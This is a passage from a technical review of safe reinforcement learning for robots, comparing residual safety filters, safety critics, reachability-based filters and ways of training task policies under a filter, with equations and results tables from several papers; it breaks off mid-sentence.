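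The imitation bonus also made the student less dependent on the guide. When Yang and colleagues evaluated the policies alone, the students performed well and safely, while the policies that had learned from the task expert without an imitation bonus were unsafe. For an engineer who eventually wants to remove the safety policy, this is the clearest evidence for teaching the new policy to imitate it. Yang and colleagues warn that the guide may be useless if the definition of a hazard or the distribution of situations changes.

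### When the robot changes

Unlike a new task, a worn joint or a weak battery changes the robot's physics. The same states remain unsafe, but different actions now lead to them. An instinct network trained on an undamaged robot might output a turn that the damaged robot can't complete.

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adapts the safety component to a changed robot instead of reusing it as is. It builds on Recovery RL, in which a safety critic estimates the risk of each task action and a recovery policy takes over when the estimate is too high.

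1. The safety critic trains on recorded data from several versions of the environment with different physics. The training searches for starting weights from which a few further updates on data from a new version will produce an accurate critic, a technique called meta-learning.
2. The critic makes those updates using a small dataset from the changed environment. The recovery policy trains on the same dataset.
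3. A task policy learns in the changed environment under their protection, while both continue to adjust to it.

The experiments covered five simulated problems, with five runs each. In two of them, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" lost power in one joint, and the joint that failed in testing differed from those that failed in the training data. Across the problems, MESA cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods and performed the task about as well. Its advantage was largest for the cheetah and the ant. In two navigation problems, it did only slightly better than a critic trained on all the recorded data together. Luo and colleagues suggest that the change in physics hardly altered which actions were safe there, so the critic did not need special training to adapt.

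The reported violation counts exclude violations that occurred while collecting the adaptation data. For the cheetah, this data consisted of 40,000 steps in the changed environment, including about 2,400 violations. A quarter of this data, or ten episodes, was nearly as good, but an eighth was clearly worse. If the data comes from logs of past accidents, no additional violations are needed. Otherwise, the damaged robot has to fail many times before its safety component can protect it.

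Meta-learning still helped when the test was less like the training data. When joints kept between 50% and 95% of their power instead of failing completely, MESA had fewer violations and performed the task better than the critic trained on all the data together.

### The position in 2026

Chuang and colleagues, whose system is the most thoroughly tested recent one, train a separate safety policy for each object and each task policy. They list a version that could filter any task policy as future work.

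They added random noise to the task actions during training, which might help the safety policy protect task policies it was not trained with. For each episode, they drew a noise level between 0 and 0.5, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. Removing the noise made no significant difference in simulation. With the rubber duck at $w = 0.5$, the hand reached 78.6% of its targets without the noise and dropped the duck on 2.5%, compared with 80.4% and 3.8% with it.

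The comparison shows that the noise did little harm, but it does not test reuse, because each version ran with the task policy it was trained with. The paper reports no experiment with an unrelated task policy.

Noise may also be a poor substitute for different task policies, because random errors mostly cancel out, while a different policy tends to differ in consistent ways. On the robot hand, once a joint is moving, raising its action by 0.3 moves its target about 0.03 radians further per step. A policy that did this at every step would shift the target by about 0.6 radians in one second (20 steps). Random noise of the same typical size, drawn afresh at each step, would shift it by only about 0.13 radians, ignoring the smoothing in the hand's controller. Training with noise therefore exposes the safety policy to many unusual actions but few of the hand positions that a different policy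 would reach.

The closest thing to a reuse test is the camera-based version of the system. Its task policy learned to imitate the motion-capture task policy, but makes different mistakes because it has to infer the object's position from images. Its safety policy learned to imitate corrections from a safety policy trained only with the motion-capture task policy. On the real hand, the camera-based safety policy reduced drops from 88 to 46 in 1,200 targets. This suggests that the corrections carry over to a task policy closely related to the original, although the camera-based safety policy had some training of its own.

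How the two policies' actions are combined may also matter. To hold a joint still, a residual policy has to cancel the task action exactly, and that action may be unlike any it was trained on. An instinct network can set the weight on the task action to zero and output zero itself, whatever the task action is. Blending and switching therefore seem better suited than residuals to protecting unfamiliar task policies, though nobody in this line of work has compared them for that purpose.

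Safety components have been reused across robots more successfully when they don't learn on top of a task policy at all. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one safety critic and one fallback policy on five tasks with four types of two-armed robot and tested them on a fifth type, leaving out each type in turn. The networks receive a description of each robot's links and joints, because the same gripper movement can be safe for one arm but make another hit an obstacle with its elbow. In simulation, the resulting safety filter reduced collisions on the unfamiliar robots without further training, and training on four types worked better than training on one. Each test robot was excluded only from the training of the safety components, which used a frozen, pre-trained model to process images and robot poses.

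Tabbara and colleagues define the critic's target as the safety margin the robot can keep if it acts as safely as possible from then on. This target does not depend on the task policy, so it stays the same when the task policy is replaced. The critic's learned estimate can still be wrong in states its training data did not cover, and a new task policy may lead the robot into those states.

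## How does it compare with methods that use a safety critic?

A safety critic can also protect a given task policy, by predicting danger instead of learning corrections. It scores each task action, and the system changes the action only if the score crosses a threshold, in most versions by switching to a fallback policy. The critic has to run on the robot at every step, whereas a residual filter like the one for the robot hand needs its critic only during training.

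### Recovery RL and SQRL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, set out the version that later papers build on. Their critic estimates the discounted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = h + (1-h)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $h$ is the hazard signal in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the robot takes there. An unsafe state scores 1, and an action that is certain to cause a violation $k$ steps later scores $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$.

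A threshold, $\varepsilon$, divides all pairs of states and actions into a safe set and a recovery set. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic scores that action in the current state.
3. If the score is at most $\varepsilon$, the robot executes the task action. If it is higher, the pair is in the recovery set, and the robot executes an action from the recovery policy, which has learned to choose actions with a low predicted risk.
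4. The critic, the recovery policy and the task policy all learn from the result.

Because the sets contain actions as well as states, a robot close to a wall keeps control as long as it proposes to turn away.

The discount and the threshold determine how early the system reacts. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, even a certain collision triggers the switch only when it is six steps away or closer, because $0.9^6$ is 0.53 and $0.9^7$ is 0.48. The critic also predicts the risk of the task and recovery policies combined, so driving towards a wall scores as dangerous only if the recovery policy would probably fail to prevent the collision. The scores become outdated when either policy changes.

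A safety critic has to learn from failures before it can predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge, where a person has to mop up after every mistake. They therefore train the critic and the recovery policy beforehand on recorded violations, which people can stage under supervision or collect from other tasks. The recordings don't need to include successful attempts at any task.

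Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with five others that train one policy for both the task and safety. They report that it traded off safety violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method on six simulated tasks, and about three times more efficiently on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles.

Recovery RL took its critic from SQRL, which *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced. SQRL samples actions from the task policy but gives zero probability to any that the critic scores as too risky, and it has no fallback policy. The critic learns in an environment where failures are acceptable, then restricts the policy while the policy adapts to a new task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on simulated navigation, four-legged walking and a five-fingered hand. Blocking actions works only if the task policy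 offers several. If a frozen policy always takes the same action in a given state and the critic rejects that action, the robot has nothing to execute.

Neither system froze the task policy. Researchers have since changed most of the other parts too. For example, many newer critics predict a physical distance instead of a probability, and some filters adjust an action instead of replacing it.

### Learning the worst future margin

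Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, finds the set of states from which a system can stay safe indefinitely. The classical method uses a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so it is impractical for complex robots. For these robots, researchers train a critic to approximate this set of states.

The designer first defines a safety margin, $\ell(x)$, which is positive in safe states and negative after a failure. For the robot hand, the margin is 0.3 metres minus the object's distance from the base of the hand. An object 12 centimetres away has a margin of 0.18. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

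$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows action $u$. If the safest possible future has margins of 0.18, 0.10 and 0.16 and never falls below 0.10 after that, the value now is 0.10. A negative value means that no action can prevent a failure.

Unlike Recovery RL's critic, this critic assumes the safest possible behavior after the current action. Its target therefore does not depend on the task policy, and neither does the target in *CrossSafe*.

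Learning by trial and error requires a discount, so the trained version is

$$Q(x,u) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u'} Q\big(f(x,u),u'\big)\Big\}$$

Chuang and colleagues trained such a critic for the hand with $\gamma = 0.997$. If the margin stays at 0.18 until an unavoidable drop leaves the object 35 centimetres away, at a margin of −0.05, the value $k$ steps before the drop is $0.18 - 0.23\,\gamma^k$. This is negative up to 81 steps ahead, or about four seconds, so the discount leaves plenty of time to react, provided that the critic can predict the drop from its observations.

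Designers use the finished critic in one of two ways. One is the switching filter described earlier, which hands control to the fallback policy when the task action's score is zero or below. Control engineers call this filter "least restrictive" because it intervenes only at the last moment. It therefore relies on the critic being accurate near the boundary.

A closest-action filter instead executes the action nearest to the task action, $u_{\text{task}}$, that still meets a condition:

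$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{task}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,u) \ge \beta\, Q\big(x, u_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

Here $u_{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback policy's action and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the fallback action scores 0.10 and the task action scores 0.04. A switching filter would execute the task action, because 0.04 is above zero. At $\beta = 0.9$, the closest-action filter requires a score of 0.09. If the score rises evenly between the two actions, the filter moves the action five-sixths of the way from the task action to the fallback action. At $\beta = 0.5$, it requires 0.05 and moves the action one-sixth of the way.

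The condition makes the robot brake gradually. Without discounting, it guarantees that the value after a step is at least $\beta$ times the value before it. At $\beta = 0.9$, a value of 0.10 can fall to 0.09 and then 0.081, but in theory it never reaches zero.

To find the closest action, Chuang and colleagues score 16 candidates on the straight line between the task action and the fallback action. This is quick, but it considers corrections in only one direction. If slightly more pressure from one finger would save a grasp, the filter can add it only by moving the whole hand towards the fallback action.

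### A filter built with ordinary Q-learning

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, train a similar critic with a standard algorithm by changing only the reward. The safety policy earns between 0 and 1 at each safe step, and more the further it is from the unsafe region. If it enters the unsafe region at time step $t$, it loses

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}$$

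*Safe Value Functions* uses a fixed penalty, whereas this penalty grows during the episode to cancel the discount. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100 at the start, 273 at step 100 and 2,039 at step 300.

From any earlier step, the discounted penalty is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 in this example, and the rewards before failure always add up to less. So however long failure takes, states from which it is unavoidable have negative value, and states from which the agent can stay safe have positive value. The designer doesn't need to estimate the delay, but the critic has to fit very large numbers in long episodes.

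The filter executes the task action if its score is above a threshold and the highest-scoring action otherwise. Sue and colleagues proved that, with deterministic dynamics, exact scores and a threshold of zero, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. Because learned scores are not exact, the researchers raise the threshold until the filter is cautious enough. For a simulated car with a no-go zone between it and its goal, they searched over settings and chose a threshold of 67.38. With that threshold, the filter completed every test episode without a violation and had the highest return of the methods that did so.

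Sue and colleagues trained a task policy alongside the filter, but each learned from its own store of data, and they say the filter therefore works with any task policy. They also tested it with policies from three other algorithms and with random actions. But their test systems were small. For example, the state of a soft robotic limb had four variables. A critic can learn about most of a state space that small, whichever task policy it trained with, but this is much harder for a 16-joint hand holding an object.

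### The head-to-head test

Chuang and colleagues compared their residual filter with both kinds of reachability filter in a simulation where 1,024 hands each tried to move the rubber duck to 50 targets. The reachability filters use a critic that predicts a range of possible margins. They average the worst share, $\alpha$, of that range, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes them more cautious. The table shows the residual filter at $w = 0.5$ and some of the 20 settings the team tried for the reachability filters. The last column is the average correction as a share of the largest possible action.

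| Filter | Targets reached | Targets with a drop | Average time to first drop | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s | – |
| Residual, $w = 0.5$ | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s | 15.3% |
| Closest-action, $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.75$ | 89.6% | 8.1% | 156 s | 6.2% |
| Closest-action, $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.95$ | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s | 17.2% |
| Closest-action, $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.95$ | 73.6% | 3.9% | 256 s | 23.4% |
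| Switching, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s | 16.5% |
| Switching, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 60.6% | 5.7% | 195 s | 30.2% |

The residual filter halved the drops and lowered success by less than one percentage point. At a similar drop rate, the share of targets reached was nine percentage points lower with the closest-action filter. The switching filter at $\alpha = 0.1$ reached even fewer targets and barely reduced the drops. At that filter's three least cautious settings, the hand dropped the duck about as often as it did with no filter. None of the 20 settings reached as many targets as the residual filter, and those with fewer drops than the residual filter reached at most 73.6% of targets.

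The residual filter, the closest-action filter at a similar drop rate and the switching filter at $\alpha = 0.1$ all changed the task action by about the same amount on average. The gap arose because the residual filter's changes were more useful, not because they were larger.

The test covered only the duck, the one object that also involved a real trade-off for the residual filter. Critic-based filters might also have done better with the other three objects, but Chuang and colleagues don't report testing them on those objects or on the real hand.

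The researchers had adapted the residual method, so they had more reason to get it working well than to do the same for its rivals. Their search over 20 settings was thorough, but it covered only settings they could change after training. The critic-based filters used fairly small networks trained on 1,024 simulated hands, while the residual filter used larger networks trained on 8,192. A bigger critic or more data might have narrowed the gap.

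The residual filter keeps most of its lead after accounting for the choice of training run. The table shows the residual run that reached the most targets out of three, and Chuang and colleagues chose the critic-based filters from three runs by the same rule. A stricter check compares the average residual run with the chosen critic run. The three residual runs averaged 80.4% of targets and 3.8% drops, while the better of the two closest-action settings near that drop rate reached 73.6% of targets with 3.9% drops. This reduces the lead from nine points to about seven, which is still substantial but no larger than the differences between residual runs.

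The two methods also trained their critics on different data. The residual filter's critic used noise-free data that only the simulator can supply. A reachability critic has to score actions on the real robot, so Chuang and colleagues trained theirs on the noisy readings available there. Having to use noisy readings is a disadvantage of critics that run on the robot, so including it makes the comparison more realistic.

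The results are good evidence that a residual filter works better for this hand and this object, but they do not establish how large its advantage is or whether it holds for other kinds of hazard.

### A critic that also makes small corrections

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, adds a critic, small corrections and a fallback policy to a frozen task policy. The critic outputs an estimate of collision risk and a cost that rises when the robot is near an obstacle or heading towards one. Its inputs are a few geometric quantities, such as the direction and speed of approach to the nearest obstacle.

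At each step, their guardrail works through these checks in order:

1. If the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle, it executes the task action.
2. If the collision risk is high and the obstacle is very close, the fallback policy takes over. Its output is a residual on the task action.
3. If the risk is moderate, or if two copies of the critic disagree strongly, the guardrail looks for a safer action near the task action. It scores 64 random candidates (96 for one of the robots), refines the best few, and executes the result only if it lowers the predicted risk by a set amount.
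4. In all other cases, it executes the task action.

Chen and Nan tested this in simulation on a point robot in two mazes, a robot arm reaching past obstacles, and an arm carrying an object over a wall. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, then the percentage in which the robot completed the task. The table shows Recovery RL at two thresholds for the wall task.

| Task | No filter | Guardrail | Recovery RL |
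|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7 / 94.0 | 29.0 / 94.3 | 40.7 / 92.0 |
| Large maze | 65.3 / 82.0 | 41.3 / 81.3 | 69.0 / 77.0 |
| Reaching past obstacles | 70 / 100 | 0 / 100 | not tested |
| Carrying over a wall | 94.0 / 90.0 | 13.3 / 95.3 | 6.0 / 0.0 ($\varepsilon = 0.5$); 97.3 / 92.0 ($\varepsilon = 0.8$) |

The guardrail reduced collisions on every task and hardly affected success. In the wall task it raised success, because without it the arm often got stuck against the wall until time ran out.

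Recovery RL did badly in the large maze and on the wall task. In the mazes, Chen and Nan ran it with a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, so it reacted to an inevitable collision only when the collision was at most six steps away. In the wall task, the lower threshold kept the arm from ever finishing, and the higher one let it hit the wall in almost every episode. Chen and Nan explain that the recovery policy's actions replaced the task policy's progress instead of building on it.

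With only its fallback policy and no small corrections, the guardrail still let the arm succeed in 95.3% of episodes, and 108 of 150 were free of collisions, compared with 9 without any filter. Switching itself was therefore not the main problem. Adding the small corrections raised the number of collision-free episodes to 130, and the fallback policy took over less often. In both mazes, the full system also had fewer collisions than either part alone. The small corrections helped more in the large maze, where the robot had longer approaches in which to correct its course, and the fallback policy helped more in the medium one.

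The percentages make the evidence from the two robot-arm tasks look stronger than it is, because each result comes from a single training run. In the reaching task, Chen and Nan count any approach closer than 2 centimetres as a collision and report none, but they also report that the arm's closest approach averaged 1.3 centimetres. Both figures can't be right if they measure the same distance, so the claim of zero collisions needs checking.

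Chen and Nan also describe a feedback problem that affects any critic that keeps learning while its filter runs. The filter intervenes most in dangerous states, so the new data contain many dangerous states where nothing went wrong, and the critic may learn that those states are safe. Chen and Nan compare this to judging a disease harmless because the treated patients survived. For a critic like Recovery RL's, a low risk score is correct as long as the rescue keeps working, but if the scores drift down, the critic may stop triggering the rescue. To counter this, Chen and Nan mix old recordings of collisions into each update.

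### Critics that estimate their own uncertainty

All of these filters fail if the critic assigns a low risk to an action it has learned little about. Chen and Nan's check for disagreement between two copies of the critic is a simple safeguard. A larger group of critics gives a better estimate but takes more computing time at every step.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, get both a risk and an uncertainty from one pass through one network. For each state and action, the critic outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (the last two are unrelated to the settings of the reachability filters). The predicted risk is $m$ squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty is

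$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The number $\nu$ measures how much evidence supports the prediction. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the uncertainty is 1 when $\nu$ is 1 and falls to 0.1 when $\nu$ is 10. Training adds an extra penalty when the critic assigns strong evidence to a wrong prediction, which discourages confident mistakes.

The robot switches to a recovery policy if the risk or the uncertainty is above its threshold. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds using recorded data they had kept out of training. The recovery policy learns only from recordings of people steering the robot back from near-failures, because exploring close to a failure could damage the hardware.

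In tests on two simulated tasks and on a real arm plugging in a USB connector, the system had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier methods that switch to a recovery policy. The task policy kept learning throughout, so the result concerns safety during learning. However, the switching rule does not change the task policy's training and would work the same way with a frozen one.

Unfamiliar actions are not necessarily dangerous, so a robot that switches away from all of them may never learn a better way to do the task. With a frozen task policy, the same rule could block harmless actions whenever the robot meets a new situation.

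### Foreseeing danger or correcting at every step

A threshold can prevent a failure only if the critic detects the danger while the fallback policy can still avert it. The critic can detect the danger of hitting a wall in time. In one of the episodes that Chen and Nan analyse in detail, the predicted risk rose well before the arm reached the wall, which left enough time for small corrections and then a brief takeover.

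An object may fall with very little warning, because a grasp can look stable until it slips. Chuang and colleagues suggest this may be one reason their residual filter compared well with the safety critics.

By their figures, the simulated hand dropped the duck about once in 2,200 steps without a filter. If the risk were spread evenly over those steps, no threshold could separate dangerous steps from safe ones, so a switching filter would have to intervene at every step or never. A residual filter could still reduce the risk a little at every step, for example by making the hand grip more firmly. The real risk is certainly not spread evenly, but the more sudden the drops are, the closer the problem comes to this case.

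Whether a trained safety policy makes small, early corrections depends partly on how its actions are penalized. The hand's filter acts at nearly every step because its action penalty is squared, whereas a fixed penalty like DESTA's makes the safety policy act only past a threshold. Critic-based filters can also make smaller, earlier corrections. The closest-action filter did better than the switching filter on the duck, and small corrections improved Chen and Nan's guardrail.

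Correcting the task action at every step reduces performance when the task needs precision, as the duck's results at the one-centimetre tolerance showed. A filter that leaves the task action unchanged on safe steps can avoid this loss, but only if its critic is accurate enough not to flag those steps as unsafe.

A critic should therefore do better when danger builds up visibly, when a safe response such as stopping exists, and when the task otherwise needs precise actions. Robots that drive and arms that work around fixed obstacles often fit this description. A critic also has an advantage when there is no good simulator, because it can learn from recorded failures, whereas the hand's residual filter needed about 790 million simulated steps. If engineers often replace the task policy, a reachability critic's target at least stays the same.

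A residual filter should do better when failures come suddenly, the robot has no simple way to stop safely, and a fast simulator is available. A hand holding a wineglass with its palm facing down meets all three conditions, including the second, because it would drop the glass if it stopped gripping. The evidence for the filter's advantage includes a direct test. No similar test has compared a residual filter with a critic on a hazard like a wall, so the evidence for the critic's advantage there is weaker and rests mostly on reasoning.

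## What is lost by keeping the task policy frozen?

Suppose a frozen task policy always proposes the shortest route to its goal, and that route crosses a hazard. The safety policy gets no reward for reaching the goal, but the penalty for constantly correcting the task policy can still lead it to take a detour rather than stop, as in the earlier example with the bounded reward.

A fixed action cost has the same effect. At $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, holding the robot still forever has a discounted cost of 10. If four interventions are enough to steer the robot around the hazard and the task policy then finishes the trip unaided, the detour costs only $0.1\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3) \approx 0.39$. The best safety policy therefore steers the robot around the hazard, provided the hazard penalty is large enough to rule out driving straight through.

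The action cost can stand in for a task reward like this only when the cheapest safe behavior also completes the task.

### When the cheapest safe behavior is not the task

The frozen policy may turn back towards the hazard after the detour. This is tolerable if it happens occasionally. A patrol robot that needs the same four interventions every ten steps incurs a total cost of about 4.1, which is less than 10. The problem is worse when the cost grows with the square of the correction and the hazard lies at the end of a dead-end corridor. If the task policy keeps proposing full speed ahead, +1, then standing still takes a correction of −1 and costs 0.1 per step, while reversing at full speed takes a correction of −2 and costs 0.4. Backing out of a corridor 30 steps long costs 10.4 in total, slightly more than standing still forever. The task policy would also drive straight back in as soon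 as the corrections stopped, so the best safety policy leaves the robot parked.

Training may also fail to find a detour that exists. If an untrained safety policy steers left, steers right or does nothing with equal probability at each step, it will steer left four times in a row about once in 81 attempts, and ten times in a row about once in 59,000. Stopping is much easier to discover. A task reward would give the policy some credit for each step of progress, whereas the action cost gives none until the interventions end.

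Finally, a detour can lead to states that the task policy never visited in training, such as a side room with the robot facing the wrong way, and the actions it proposes there may be useless. If the robot drives in harmless circles, intervening would not increase the safety policy's reward, because circling is not penalized. Training could favor a single correction that sends the robot into such a room, because its penalty is 0.1, compared with 0.39 for a proper detour. The instinct network's reward does not have this problem, because it includes progress towards the goal.

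Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that the smallest correction at each step is not necessarily the best one for long-run task performance. A fixed task policy can therefore be a poor choice once a filter starts changing its actions, even if it was the best one without the filter.

### Letting the task policy learn under the filter

One remedy is to keep training the task policy while the filter runs, so that the policy learns to propose the safe route itself. Engineers have worried that a filter would hinder this learning. Studies of control systems have found that a task policy with no information about its filter may repeatedly attempt the same unsafe action, which makes the robot oscillate, or "chatter".

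Oh, Nguyen and colleagues addressed the worry in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Their proof that a filter need not reduce a task policy's eventual performance, which the section on reuse introduced, has four conditions apart from some technical requirements:

- There is a safe set of the kind that reachability analysis looks for, and the proof uses the largest one.
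- The filter is perfect. It replaces an action only if that action could take the agent out of the safe set, and the replacement always keeps the agent inside.
- The physics, the reward and the filter stay the same throughout, and the reward is bounded.
- Every training episode starts in the safe set.

Under these conditions, the agent never fails during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place. If the trained policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the return of the policy and filter together is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never fails.

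The result holds because the filter turns every unsafe action into a safe one and leaves every safe action available. An agent in the filtered environment can therefore do exactly what a perfectly safe agent can do, so the best achievable return is the same. The argument fails if the filter also blocks harmless actions, because the best policy may need them.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks and five training runs for each method. One of their filters simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then followed a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a known safe state. This filter had no violations. Another filter used a learned critic and had some violations, but fewer than either of two baselines without a filter. With both filters, the task policies matched or exceeded the baselines' final performance.

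The perfect record depended on having a simulator to check each action and on the car being safe once it stopped, unlike a hand holding a wineglass. More importantly, the theorem applies only to a task policy that learns under the filter, not a frozen one, so it is an argument for unfreezing the task policy.

### When the task policy keeps proposing blocked actions

Real filters are imperfect, especially early in training. Suppose an untrained filter lets the robot take a dangerous shortcut a few times. The task policy gets a high reward and learns to prefer the shortcut. It may keep proposing the shortcut even after the filter improves and blocks it.

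Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, propose a correction for this. They point out that Recovery RL treats the task policy's proposal as if the robot had executed it, which makes the intervention part of the environment, and they argue that this does not solve the problem. In their method, the task policy's critic learns from the target

$$Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{if } a \text{ is safe enough in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

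When the filter blocks a proposed action, the algorithm moves that action's value towards zero and updates the replacement action's value from the observed outcome.

The method gives blocked actions a value of zero, so it requires rewards that are never negative. In a task that subtracts 1 for every step, the allowed actions would have negative values and the blocked ones would look best. A designer would first have to shift the rewards so that none were negative.

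In its simplest form, the filter divides the acceptable chance of a violation per episode by the number of steps. With a 5% limit and 100 steps, it allows an action only if the chance of an eventual violation, with the fallback policy in control afterwards, is below 0.05%. Goodall and Belardinelli proved that the system then stays within the 5% limit whatever the task policy proposes, as long as the risk estimates are right and the fallback policy is safe enough from the starting states. The guarantee would therefore also cover a frozen task policy.

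Their performance guarantee requires the task policy to learn. The task policy's values converge to those of the best policy that respects the limit at each step, provided that the problem is small enough to store a value for every state and action, rewards are bounded and non-negative, learning rates are suitable, and dangers become apparent within a fixed number of steps.

In four small environments with known physics, the method had higher returns than *ProbShield*, an earlier method with formal guarantees, and met the required safety level in three. In the fourth, its measured safety was 95.1% against a required 96%, a gap about as large as the reported uncertainty. A version with neural networks also had higher returns than competing methods on the Atari game Seaquest, with few violations, but there the guarantees depend on the accuracy of the learned model of the game.

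### How much adaptation is worth

*FAITH* measures the benefit of letting the task policy adapt to a learned filter. The filter adds a correction to the task action, and the task policy trains on the task reward alone with the filter in place. When Zhang, Singh and their co-authors removed the task policy's adaptation to the filter, the average return in a simulated driving task called Car-Circle fell from 19.20 to 8.96, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%.

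The size of the drop is uncertain because each variant had three training runs and the worse variant's results varied widely. Training the filter on data from the unadapted policy may also have made the filter itself worse. But the direction is clear, and in a simpler task where a point moves along a line, the return also fell and violations appeared.

A test on a simulated humanoid gives a much smaller figure. The robot had to follow walking commands while keeping clear of a protected area. In the comparison system, a hand-designed filter adjusted the speed commands of a fixed walking policy that had trained without any safety terms. Over 4,096 episodes per system:

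| System | Safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Walking policy, no filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Fixed walking policy, cautious filter | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Fixed walking policy, less cautious filter | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Task policy trained under a learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

At equal safety, the adapted policy earned about 8% more return than the fixed one. The fixed policy could match that return, but with about 12 unsafe episodes instead of 2. The two policies also used different filters, so adaptation may not explain all of this small gap.

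How much performance is lost by freezing the task policy therefore depends heavily on the task. A walking policy can still walk well when it receives a different speed command, but a driving policy that never learned to deal with a wall may spend its time choosing actions that the filter overrides. The real robot hand lost 3.7 percentage points of its targets, which is closer to the walking robot's loss.

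### Training both policies together

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) introduces SEditor, which trains a proposing policy and an editing policy at the same time. The proposing policy learns only to maximize the task reward. The editing policy observes the proposal and outputs an edit. As with the robot hand's residual, the agent adds the edit to the proposal and clips the sum to the allowed range. SEditor doubles the edit first, so the editing policy can turn any proposal into any allowed action, such as 1 into −1.

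SEditor differs most from the designs in earlier sections in what an edit costs. The editing policy loses

$$\max\big(0,\; Q(s,u) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the predicted task return, $u$ is the proposal and $a$ is the executed action. If a large edit leaves the robot's prospects unchanged, it costs nothing, while a tiny edit that ruins the task is expensive. Under this cost, sending the robot into a side room to drive in circles would be a bad choice, because the predicted return would drop.

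Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 Safety Gym tasks and two car-racing tasks, with nine training runs for each. They allowed one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the rate in the original Safety Gym experiments. Their score is task performance relative to an unconstrained agent, multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when violations exceed the limit. SEditor averaged 1.10. A single policy with a network twice the usual size and an automatically tuned penalty averaged 0.67, so SEditor's advantage did not come from having more parameters.

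They also replaced the measure of an edit's effect on the task with the distance between the original and edited actions, which is close to what most safety policies on a frozen task policy use. This made little difference on the Safety Gym tasks, but the return fell sharply on the racing tasks, and the agent hardly improved on the track with obstacles. Distance is evidently a good substitute for the effect on the task in some environments and a very bad one in others.

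A designer could use the same cost with a frozen task policy by training a critic to predict the task return. Training the critic requires access to the task reward but not to the task policy's weights.

Yu and colleagues write that a pre-trained proposing policy "cannot be frozen" in their system, because the best proposals change as the editing policy changes. The proposing policy does have to keep changing to reach the best possible performance, but a frozen one would not necessarily fail. They left the use of a pre-trained policy to future work, so their experiments don't show how much performance would be lost by freezing it.

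### Learning a complete safe policy from a frozen one

*Safety Correction from Baseline* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses an unsafe policy as a teacher. This baseline policy learns the task and ignores the hazards. A safe policy learns to choose actions as close as possible to the baseline's while meeting a safety constraint. The weight on the constraint starts at zero, so the safe policy first copies the baseline and then gradually departs from it where the baseline is dangerous. During training, each action comes from one of the two policies, chosen at random, and afterwards the safe policy runs alone.

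The baseline can be a learning policy, a pre-trained network or a hand-written controller, and it can stay frozen while the safe policy adapts to a new, risky environment. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to push a cube to a target without touching an obstacle. With a frozen, pre-trained baseline, the safe policy succeeded about 80% of the time. Other safe learning algorithms never succeeded when trained from scratch, and those that first copied the baseline stayed below 30%. The baseline with a simple correction layer, similar to the one by Dalal and colleagues, succeeded about 50% of the time.

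A test with a four-legged robot shows how staying close to a baseline can lower the return, although the baseline and the safe policy learned together. The safe policy reached a return of 898 after 500,000 steps, while the best conventional algorithm reached 944 but needed 10 million. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach finds only a near-optimal policy, since imitating the baseline is a different objective from maximizing the reward safely. Their policy also had fewer violations, 1.77 per episode compared with 2.71, so some of the 5% gap in return may reflect more cautious behavior. Both tests used three training runs.

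### Freezing the safe policy instead

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, reverse the arrangement. They freeze a policy that is already known to be safe, and limit how far a new task policy can move away from it. If $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the safe policy and $\pi_{\text{task}}$ the new one, the limit is

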